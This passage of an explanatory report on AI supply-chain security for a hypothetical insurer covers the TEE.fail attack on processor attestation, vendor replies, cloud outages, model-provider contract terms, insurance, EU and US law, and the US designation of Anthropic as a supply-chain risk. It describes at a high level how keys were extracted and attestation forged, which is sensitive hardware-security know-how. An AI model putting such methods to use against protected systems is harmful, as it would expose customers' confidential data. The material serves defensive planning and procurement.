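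The team broke two guarantees: the secrecy of data in memory and the reliability of attestation. They extracted keys from protected memory on both Intel and AMD processors. They also took a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false statements for any computer, including one with no protection at all. Finally, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, and ran GPU work unprotected while passing the checks. They did not need to break into the GPU, because nothing firmly tied its report to the machine that presented it.

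This makes the attack more serious than its need for physical access suggests. Without entering cloud company A's building, a criminal can buy a server, extract its key at home, and offer "confidential" computing to customers who check only the attestation. The danger is much smaller for a customer whose machine really is in a well-guarded data centre. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

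#### The chip makers' replies

The researchers told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but says the product is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says a software update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

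The companies have a point, since Intel had described this limit in a 2021 publication. But customers could easily have misunderstood the limit. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, write that the threat model includes attackers with physical access to the host and excludes only sophisticated attacks such as opening up the chip. A buyer told that confidential computing removes the need to trust the operator would have had good reason to expect protection against a $1,000 device.

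A vendor may still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and the company released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. Unlike the earlier flaw, this one could be fixed in firmware.

### What has changed since

The main response has been to add proof of who holds the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out Intel's proposal for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A customer could then reject a valid attestation from a machine whose owner it doesn't know. The proposal is still a draft, and a company's signature can't show that its own staff haven't opened the server.

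*Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the processor's statement to evidence from a separate security chip in the same server, so that an attacker can't combine statements from different machines. Its developers built a version on Google Cloud servers. A registry project, also called Proof of Cloud, plans to adopt the design, but so far it relies on people to check in person that a machine is where its provider claims.

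Large cloud companies differ in what they offer in the meantime. The comparison below comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on this technology.

| Service | Does the hardware encrypt memory? | Does the provider sign a statement that the machine is its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, confidential virtual machines | Yes | No, though work was reportedly under way; a separate service for containers does |
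| Microsoft Azure, confidential virtual machines | Yes | Yes, but customers can't match the Microsoft software beneath theirs to its published source code |
| Amazon Nitro | No | Yes |

All three still require the customer to trust the provider. That is reasonable for most firms, because providers guard their buildings well and would lose much of their business if they stole from customers.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

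Cloud computing can also fail with no attacker involved. At 06:48 UTC on 20 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Amazon attributes this to the automated system that maintains the service's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Two copies of a program were updating the entry at once. One was delayed and put back an old version, which the other then deleted as out of date, leaving the entry empty.

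Amazon restored the entry in under three hours. But its system for starting new virtual machines, which depended on DynamoDB, had built up a backlog and didn't fully recover until 20:50 UTC, 14 hours after the fault began. The AI search service Perplexity went down, and its chief executive blamed the Amazon fault. This fault was obvious within minutes, unlike the silent faults inside a model provider's service.

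Virtual machines that were already running mostly stayed up, but firms that had planned to start a replacement after a failure could not do so in that region. Firms with a machine already running elsewhere had a better chance of staying in service. A similar fault at cloud company A could have stopped the insurer's claims assistant for most of a working day.

A second region would not be enough if a failure hit a provider's regions worldwide. Only a second provider would help in that case. In June 2025, a faulty policy update reached Google Cloud's regions around the world within seconds and crashed the system that checks customers' requests.

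### Choosing controls for rented machines

The insurer should rent a dedicated server for work on customers' letters and use shared servers for work that isn't sensitive. A dedicated server would have kept other customers' containers away from the NVIDIA flaw, and it also helps against newer attacks on the GPU itself. In August 2026, OSG, which supports shared computing for researchers, warned its members about GPUThor, a way of corrupting GPU memory by accessing it in certain patterns (OSG, 2026). Error correction had stopped two earlier attacks of this type, but GPUThor can overwhelm it. If the insurer can't afford a dedicated server, it should at least ask for a separate virtual machine.

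Prompt patching fully closed the container flaw, but it does not protect against TEE.fail. Whoever runs the server needs to watch for NVIDIA's bulletins and use the temporary workaround if the update must wait for testing. Such a fix is one of the exceptions to the insurer's release delay.

Attestation is still worth using because it makes it harder for a dishonest administrator or an intruder to read the letters remotely. The insurer should also check that the building housing the machines is secure. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting statements only from particular processors known to be in secure places. The insurer can ask cloud company A for the identifiers of its machines and refuse to send the decryption key to any other machine. It would then reject a statement signed with a key from a criminal's own server, even though the signature was valid.

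For firmware, NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies recommend signed firmware and drivers, verified boot, and a separate network for managing the machines. In verified boot, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before starting it. The cloud company should also check or reinstall firmware whenever a server passes from one customer to another. The insurer can seldom do either itself, and published measurements are only a partial substitute. Google, for example, publishes signed measurements of its firmware but not the source code, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is what Google intended but can't determine everything it does.

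To prepare for outages, the insurer needs a small copy of its most important services already running in another region, or with another provider if a longer stoppage would be serious. Staff should switch to the copy for an hour every few months. Otherwise they may discover during a real outage that it relies on the failed region for its passwords or approved models.

### Clauses for rented computing

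Security duties depend on what the insurer rents. The insurer probably has to update NVIDIA's toolkit itself on a bare server, but only the provider can do so on a managed service. A shared-responsibility clause should therefore name who maintains each layer, including the firmware, drivers, container software and operating system. Otherwise, each side may assume the other has installed the fix.

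A patching clause should set the cloud company a deadline. For a critical flaw on a shared server, the insurer could reasonably demand a patch within 48 hours of the chip maker's bulletin, because Wiz published a working example of the attack two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. If the company can't test the update in time, the clause should require it to apply the workaround and notify customers. NVIDIA has no contract with the insurer and issues its bulletins "as is", so the insurer can enforce only the cloud company's promise.

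The data-location clause should list every region where the letters may be stored or processed, including backups and the second region. If it names only the main region, switching to the second region during an outage would breach it. Location also affects which governments can demand access. The Ritual engineer warns in the post that a cloud company under a secret legal order might hand over data without anyone touching the server, which would make a memory-tapping device unnecessary.

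The contract should have a separate clause on physical access, because Intel and AMD leave this risk to whoever runs the building. The cloud company should promise to keep the insurer's work in named data centres, record everyone who opens a server, and report any machine that goes missing or leaves for repair. Smaller GPU companies often rent space in someone else's building, so they need a flow-down clause that holds the owner to the same promises. The insurer is unlikely to get a tour of a large provider's data centre, but it can ask for an independent auditor's report and check that it covers the buildings named in the contract.

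## What supplier contracts promise and what they pay

A buyer like the insurer would want the clauses suggested so far, but model providers start from their own standard terms, which many customers accept with a click. Those terms protect customers' data fairly well but promise little about the quality of the model, and the provider pays little if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers businesses that use its models. The version dated 17 June 2025 was still current in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, which forms part of the contract, adds privacy and security duties.

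The table uses the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's main contract, the Services Agreement. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, and the clauses that ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes from it have the same wording as the May 2025 edition. For personal data, the table uses the addendum (OpenAI, 2025) that also took effect on 1 January 2026. The last column covers the Apache 2.0 licence, which many free models use.

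| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apache 2.0 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security commitments | Access controls, encryption, yearly penetration test and outside audit | Similar, in more detail | None |
| Breach notice | "Without undue delay", for personal data | Within 48 hours of becoming aware, for personal data | None |
| Use of customer data | Not for improving its services, unless the customer agrees | Not for training models | Does not arise if the user runs the model itself |
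| Subprocessors | 30 days to object; if no solution, either side may end the affected services, with a refund of prepaid fees | 15 days to object on privacy or security grounds; the parties then look for a solution | Does not arise |
| Model changes and retirement | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; five business days to decide to leave | No set notice period in the main terms | No duty to update; the user may keep its copy |
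| Audit | Yearly report; inspection where data-protection law requires it | Reports; inspection about once a year, on agreed terms | None |
| Warranty | The service will materially match its documentation | Only that Anthropic may lawfully sign the contract | None |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months; indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct exempt | Fees in the previous 12 months; indemnities exempt | No liability, except where the law requires it |
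| Termination | For a serious breach not corrected within 30 days, or insolvency | At will; Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Permanent, but patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the work |

Google offers more protection against retirement. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-written summary of the version of 12 October 2026, reports that Google must give 12 months' notice before it ends a service or a material function. A single version of a model may not count as either, so a buyer should ask whether it does. Google also disclaims all warranties. On the Vertex AI service, its extra indemnity for generative AI covers only generally available versions of models such as Gemini, so a firm that builds on a preview version is not covered.

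### How the clauses work after a theft

Suppose a thief gets into the model provider's systems and copies letters from the insurer's policyholders.

Security standards and control over subcontractors are meant to prevent this. Anthropic, for example, promises to give staff only the access they need, to require a second login factor and to encrypt stored data. If the thief used an account without the promised second factor, the insurer has a claim for breach of contract. If the provider kept all its promises and the thief still got in, the insurer probably has no claim, because the provider promised only to take precautions, not that they would work. Both providers' lists of security measures (OpenAI's is version 111124) deal mainly with keeping data secret. Neither includes a promise to check models for backdoors or to keep answers at a certain standard.

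A customer can object to a new subprocessor only if it hears about the change in time. OpenAI may announce a new subprocessor in a blog post, and it emails only customers who subscribe to its list, so the insurer should subscribe.

Notice and audit clauses help customers find out about harm. The theft of the letters would trigger the notice duty because they contain personal data, but the theft of confidential business plans might not. A drop in the quality of a model's answers would not trigger it either, so the duty would not have applied to Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. The two contracts also define a breach differently, which matters if the thief came in through a cloud company. OpenAI's definition covers personal data that its subprocessors hold, whereas Anthropic's refers to a breach of "Anthropic's security", so the parties could dispute whether a breach at a cloud company counts.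 In both contracts the notice period starts when the provider becomes aware of the breach, so any delay further up the chain also delays notice to the insurer.

After such a theft, the insurer could ask to inspect Anthropic's controls and would not have to pay Anthropic's costs, though it would for a routine inspection. The two sides must first agree on scope and dates. Small customers will more often rely on the yearly audit report and the summary of the latest penetration test, which Anthropic provides on request.

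Deletion limits the harm, since a thief cannot take letters the provider no longer has. Both providers promise to delete customers' data within 30 days of the end of the contract, with exceptions such as legal duties to keep it. Because a contract can run for years before that promise applies, the insurer should also choose a short retention period in the service's settings. OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for that choice.

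Suspending service can also limit harm, but the standard terms give the right to suspend to the provider. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access during an attack on its service, if one of its own vendors cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic owes nothing for the resulting losses. The insurer can always stop sending requests, but under a contract with a minimum spend it would still have to pay that minimum.

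Indemnities shift the cost of harm to the provider, but these two providers' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims. If policyholders sue the insurer over the stolen letters, neither provider has to pay. Even a copyright claim may not be covered. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude a model's output from the indemnity if the customer changed it or combined it with anyone else's products. Read literally, that could exclude most business software, including an assistant with outside tools. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

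Under the same OpenAI terms, updated on 13 November 2026, customers are responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf and use third-party apps in ChatGPT at their own risk. A business that added a malicious email tool to ChatGPT would therefore have little chance of making OpenAI pay for a resulting leak.

### What a customer recovers from a $3 million loss

Suppose a customer pays a provider $200,000 a year, and the provider's breach of contract costs it $3 million. With a cap of 12 months' fees, it can recover at most

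200,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 0.067, or about 7%.

The customer may well get less. Both caps depend on what it paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that joined three months ago and has paid $50,000 would recover under 2% of its loss. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute service. Even with a higher cap, a customer whose remaining costs, such as investigators' fees, come to $120,000 would recover only that amount, or 4% of its loss.

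OpenAI's terms are a little better on this point. The exclusion of indirect losses does not apply if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality promises. The cap on total liability still applies, so the customer could add lost profits to its claim but would receive no more than $200,000.

If the $3 million were damages in a copyright suit that the indemnity covers, an exception to the cap would make the provider pay all of it. OpenAI's cap also does not apply to gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that this exception is in the current edition of the terms. Gross negligence would be hard to prove because most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's own records. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although many jurisdictions do not let a company limit its liability for deliberate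 harm.

The liability cap also doesn't apply to indemnities the customer owes the provider. OpenAI requires customers to cover third-party claims related to their applications or content. If policyholders sued OpenAI over the insurer's assistant, the insurer might have to pay OpenAI's costs without limit, while its own claim against OpenAI would be capped at $200,000. Anthropic asks for a similar indemnity for the data a customer submits, but excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 terms have no matching exclusion. A buyer who can negotiate only one point of liability should consider asking for this exclusion, since it removes an unlimited risk and is a small concession for the provider.

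Raising the cap is less valuable than it sounds. To cover the whole $3 million, it would have to be 15 years' fees. A cap of three years' fees would raise the maximum to $600,000. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year (only an illustration), the extra $400,000 is worth about

0.01 × 400,000 = $4,000 a year,

before the cost of winning the case. Both providers send disputes to arbitration, after 45 days of talks at Anthropic and 60 at OpenAI.

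A customer should also check which contract covers each service it uses. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, a separate contract for merchants, caps OpenAI's total liability at $1,000.

### What OpenAI demands as a buyer

OpenAI asks its suppliers for much more than it gives its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), updated on 23 June 2025, applies to firms that sell it goods, services or software. The stricter *Professional services security measures* (2026), updated on 26 June 2026, applies to subcontractors that provide professional services.

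| Subject | What OpenAI promises customers | What it demands of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | "Without undue delay", for breaches of personal data | 48 hours, even for suspected incidents; 24 hours for professional services subcontractors |
| Changes | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality | Notice before any material change that could affect the safety of OpenAI's data |
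| Further subcontractors | Notice and a right to object | Equally strict written terms; for professional services, OpenAI's written approval first |
| Inspection | Where data-protection law requires it | Records and premises, until a year after the contract ends |

If a supplier's breach of the measures causes an incident, the supplier must also repay what OpenAI spends on required notices, call centres and credit monitoring. Subcontractors must repair critical flaws within 15 days, high-severity flaws within 30 and moderate ones within 90. Their staff may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval.

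These documents are good evidence of what a well-informed buyer considers reasonable, and a small buyer can borrow from them. They are weaker evidence of what suppliers agree to, since OpenAI may accept less from a cloud company it can't easily replace. Even the terms OpenAI asks for make the repayment of costs subject to a liability limit.

### Evidence on what suppliers accept

The State of AI wiki repeats survey results from March 2025 by TermScout, a contract analysis company, and CodeX, a Stanford University centre. In the survey, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 92% claimed broad rights to use data, and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. A warranty that the product would match its documentation appeared in 17% of contracts. By these figures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms are better than most, since both restrict the use of customers' data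 and include an indemnity.

The wiki rates the figures as highly credible but lists no sample size or funder beside them, so they are best treated as a rough guide. It also lists Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, which differs from the current terms. In a larger count by ConductAtlas, 281 of 343 platforms have a clause of the same type as OpenAI's exceptions to its cap. But the examples include a medical service and an AI video generator that only disclaim liability, so the count does not show how many suppliers accept exceptions.

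Both sources describe what contracts contain but not what suppliers concede when customers ask, and negotiated contracts are usually confidential. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, and later changes to those terms generally don't apply to it. Clauses that a customer prints on its own purchase order have no effect. A small firm that wants a special promise should therefore put it in an order form that both sides sign, rather than rely on a salesperson's email.

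### What cyber insurance adds

Insurance can pay for losses that a supplier's contract leaves with the customer. A typical cyber policy covers the firm's own losses, such as investigators' fees, data recovery and lost income, as well as claims by people whose data leaked. The insurer in the example would buy this cover from another company, its underwriter.

If the policy has a $2 million limit and a $100,000 deductible and covers the entire $3 million loss, the insurer pays $2 million. The provider's $200,000 would reduce the remaining $1 million to $800,000, although the insurer may be entitled to part of the $200,000. Most of the recovery comes from the insurance, so the policy deserves at least as much attention as the liability cap.

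Insurance against a supplier's outage usually starts paying only after a waiting period of several hours. A policy with a ten-hour wait would have paid nothing for OpenAI's half-hour fault in March 2026, and would have covered at most the last four hours of a 14-hour outage. Such insurance is even less suited to silent faults, because many policies require a security failure or an interruption, and weeks of poor answers from a working service may be neither. If those answers lead to wrong decisions about claims, professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, may fit better.

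Some exclusions matter especially to AI customers. Many policies do not cover liability that a firm accepted only by contract, which could include the unlimited indemnity to OpenAI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, so a firm shouldn't assume that its general policy will fill gaps in its cyber policy. A firm should ask its underwriter in writing whether it is covered for a poisoned model, a thief's use of its model account, and a supplier's faulty answers. It should also complete the application accurately, because an underwriter may refuse to pay if the firm claimed a control that it didn't have.

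### The case against relying on contracts

Most buyers have little bargaining power. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, and OpenAI treats continued use as acceptance of a change. Joint purchasing can help. Thirty small insurers that each pay $200,000 a year would together bring a provider $6 million and could share the cost of a lawyer. But even large purchasing schemes may get standard wording. A copy of OpenAI's agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, has the same clause on service changes as the public version.

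Standard clauses help small buyers more because they don't have to be negotiated. Both providers' addenda include the European Commission's 2021 clauses for sending personal data abroad, so a small firm gets the same text as a bank. The providers accept these clauses largely because of data-protection law. No equally established set covers model changes or faulty answers.

A more basic objection is that customers cannot check many of the promises. The insurer could not reliably tell from a model's answers whether the provider had kept its promise not to train on the letters. Certification is the best available response, because an independent auditor can look at systems that customers never see. But it is only a partial one, since a leaked master key was working at the time of LiteLLM's audit report. OpenAI seems to agree, since it requires yearly audits of its suppliers and also keeps the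 right to inspect them.

Customers also have no contract with most firms in the supply chain. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers of cloud infrastructure in June 2026, along with firms for traffic routing, billing, login and user support. Anthropic must impose similar data-protection duties on these firms through flow-down clauses, and it is liable for their failures as for its own, up to the same cap. The definition of a subprocessor covers only firms that process customers' personal data, so it excludes a labelling firm that works on training data or a chip maker.

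Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that if the insurer buys through another platform, that platform's own terms apply, so the 48-hour notice may not apply. Some software firms address this openly. For example, BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026), a draft from a German software company, sets out extra data-protection terms for customers whose work goes to Anthropic's models.

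Finally, a promise to pay is worth little if the supplier has no money. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer end the contract if OpenAI becomes insolvent, but that does not return prepaid fees or compensate for earlier losses. With small suppliers, the insurer can reduce this risk by paying monthly and requiring them to carry insurance, which may still pay after the supplier fails. For ordinary software, the two sides can leave a copy of the source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier closes. A large model provider is unlikely to do that with its weights.

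These objections are strongest against clauses that only promise money. A notice clause is useful even when the supplier's liability is capped at a low amount, because the insurer can replace a stolen key within hours of a warning. The insurer will also find small suppliers more willing to negotiate than large providers. The firm that supplies its records tool is the best place to start, because that tool can write to claim files.

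### Five clauses for a small buyer

The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer. Each clause comes with evidence that a non-specialist can ask for.

1. You will phone and email our named contact within 48 hours of first suspecting an incident that could affect our data, our keys or the results we receive, including an incident at one of your suppliers. As evidence, the supplier can take part in a test call twice a year and show its incident log to an auditor.

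2. You will give us 30 days' notice before you change or retire the version we use, except for urgent security fixes, and we may leave with a refund of unused fees if the new version fails our agreed tests. The insurer can check this against dated release notes, version numbers in its own logs and its daily test results.

3. You will give us a current list of every firm that can read our data or change your product, hold each contracted firm to the same security duties, and answer for its failures as for your own. The evidence is the list, with the date of its last review, and the security pages of one or two signed subcontracts.

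4. You will use our data only to serve us, and delete it within 30 days of our request, including copies at your subcontractors and, by a stated date, in backups. The supplier can show its retention settings and sign a record of each deletion. The insurer can also plant an invented customer in the data and later ask the supplier to search for the name. Finding it would prove a failure, but not finding it would prove little.

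5. If you break your security or confidentiality duties, you will pay for investigation, required notices, replacement keys and credit monitoring, up to $1 million or five times our yearly fees, whichever is more, and carry insurance for at least that amount. The insurer should get the insurance certificate directly from the supplier's underwriter or broker, and ask for a new one each year.

If a supplier refuses a clause, the insurer should note the refusal in its supply-chain map and strengthen its own controls instead. For example, if the records tool firm won't promise quick notice, the insurer can give the tool a key that expires every day and allows changes only to the open claim file.

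## What the law requires of AI suppliers and their customers

The law can supply some of the clauses that a small buyer lacks the power to negotiate. The European Union imposes duties that govern the relationship between suppliers and customers, while the US federal government mainly sets conditions for firms that want to sell to it. If the insurer is in Dublin, the paid suppliers on its map must therefore accept certain terms to keep its business, but if it is in Ohio, it has to negotiate most of those terms itself.

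### European duties and their dates

Three EU laws matter most to the insurer. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| DORA, Article 30: terms in contracts with technology suppliers | 17 January 2025 |
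| AI Act, Article 53: information about general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14: reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 25: written agreements with suppliers to high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
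| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |

Article 25 was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which National Law Review dates to 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 25 is in section 3. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need before they have to comply.

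### The written agreement for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a system is generally high-risk if it does certain sensitive work, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of certain products. The "provider" is the firm that sells the system or puts it into use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, protect it against poisoned training data and tampered models, which it can hardly do without its suppliers' help.

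Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any outside firm whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process is part of it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Act's explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers involved in training, retraining and testing models, so a labelling firm may count as a supplier too.

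Article 25 leaves the details of the agreement to the parties, setting no deadline for reporting an incident and no minimum liability. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the EU's AI Office may publish free model contract terms, but their use would be voluntary. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the fixed roles in the Act. For example, the agreement binds the provider's direct supplier, but the article doesn't require that supplier to sign a matching agreement with its own suppliers.

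#### The open-source exception

Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement. This is sensible because a volunteer can't sign a contract with every company that downloads a package. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that an open-source system is still subject to the Act if it is high-risk. The exception therefore relieves only the supplier, and a firm that builds a high-risk system from open-source components has to do the missing checks itself.

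This exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a provider that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded general-purpose model still needs an agreement with the model's developer, who may have no reason to sign. A practical solution may be to get the model from a cloud company or software firm that will sign.

#### When the insurer becomes a provider

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's list covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance, and the assistant answers questions about burst pipes. But if the insurer adapted a general assistant bought from a software firm to price health policies, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had written very little of the software.

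The software firm would have to cooperate. The 2026 amendments require it to provide, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the firm can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The insurer should look for such a statement before it starts work.

### What model developers must tell their customers

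Article 53 already applies to general-purpose models, whether or not the customer's system is high-risk. A developer must give firms that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This information must include acceptable uses, architecture, input limits, the software needed for integration and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. It would help the insurer fill some of the gaps in its AI bill of materials.

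The list still includes little information about security. It omits a hash of the weights, the names of the developer's own suppliers and the results of backdoor tests. Developers may also protect trade secrets, so the entry on training data may be very general.

Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers of those models must also secure the model and the computers it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act does not require them to send these reports to customers.

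### The contract terms that DORA requires

DORA is more useful to the Dublin insurer than the AI Act, because it covers ordinary technology services and has applied for almost two years. It puts the duty on the financial firm, which may buy technology services only under a contract that includes certain terms. A supplier can refuse those terms, but it would then lose customers throughout the EU's financial sector.

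Every contract must describe the service, say whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it, and set out service levels and termination rights. It must also state where the supplier will store and process data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing this. The supplier must protect the data, return it if the contract ends or the supplier fails, and help after an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand.

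Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important" function, which claims handling probably is. The contract must then set measurable performance targets and require the supplier to test its emergency plans and give notice of anything that might seriously affect the service. It must also provide a transition period for moving to another supplier and an unrestricted right to inspect and audit. Anthropic's standard terms restrict inspections, so the insurer would need a supplement.

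DORA sets no liability cap and no standard for the quality of a model's answers, but the insurer could make its daily test of 150 questions one of the required performance targets. The insurer must also keep a register of its technology contracts, and this register can share much of its content with the supply-chain map. The insurer remains responsible to its regulator whatever its suppliers do.

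### Who must report an incident, and when

Suppose the small firm behind the insurer's records tool discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that an attacker is using a flaw in its software. If the firm sells the tool as a product in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act gives it until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send the authorities an early warning and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

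The firm must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves, but the law doesn't set a deadline in hours for this. The authorities could therefore know about the flaw on Tuesday while the insurer is still waiting to be told, so a contract clause requiring notice within 48 hours remains useful.

If the insurer classifies the incident as major under DORA, it must send its regulator a first report within four hours of that decision, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one a month later. If customers' personal data leaked, data-protection law also requires the supplier to tell the insurer "without undue delay".

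The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also covers severe incidents in a supplier's own systems, including those that could put malicious code on customers' machines. The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 closely fits that description and came about six weeks after the duty began. The duty applies to software that a company supplies commercially in the EU, not to packages that hobbyists give away. A model rented over the internet is usually a service rather than a product, so it generally falls outside this law.

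### Applying the rules to the insurer's suppliers

| Supplier to the Dublin insurer | What it must provide | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | DORA contract terms; Article 53 information | Hidden behaviour in the weights; weeks of poor answers, unless a performance target covers them |
| Document store | DORA contract terms | Planted instructions in customers' letters |
| Records tool firm | DORA contract terms; notice of exploited flaws, if the tool is a product | A fixed number of hours for telling the insurer |
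| Developer of the free proxy | Notice of exploited flaws, if it supplies the software commercially | Audit, compensation and help after an attack |
| Stranger who published the letter-sorting model | Usually nothing | Malicious code, backdoors and later corrections |

Legal protection is weakest for the free components, although the open-source proxy had the highest risk score on the insurer's map.

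### American rules for government suppliers

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has three provisions on AI security. Section 1512 required the Department of Defense to adopt a policy within 180 days covering threats such as tampered models, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys, including protection against data poisoning and theft of model weights. The department must include this framework in its contract requirements. Section 1532 bars the department, and contractors in their work for it, from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other firms linked to rival countries.

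In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, published a draft contract clause for AI. The draft was released for comment and was not binding by itself. It would require suppliers to use American AI systems, keep government data out of model training, report incidents within 72 hours, and let agencies use the AI for any lawful purpose. The main contractor would be responsible for the model developer's compliance, and the clause would override the developer's standard terms. A reseller could therefore be making promises to the government that the developer had never made to the reseller.

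None of this gives an insurer in Ohio any rights against its suppliers. The insurer's main duties come from state insurance law, which requires it to choose its technology suppliers carefully, make them protect its data, and report certain incidents to the regulator within three business days. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but does not require them to tell their customers. The Ohio insurer can ask for the same terms that DORA requires, but if a supplier refuses, it cannot cite a law requiring them.

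### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The US government can also exclude a supplier altogether by designation. It used this power against Anthropic in 2026, and as of September Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, saying Claude was not safe for either.

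On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

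| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Set aside the designation on 27 August | Upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
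| Next step | Appeal, still open in October | Request for a rehearing, undecided on 20 November |

#### The department's case and Anthropic's reply

The department drew its reasons largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the two restrictions gave the company a veto over military operations and that the company could change the model's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which raised doubts about whether the software would keep working.

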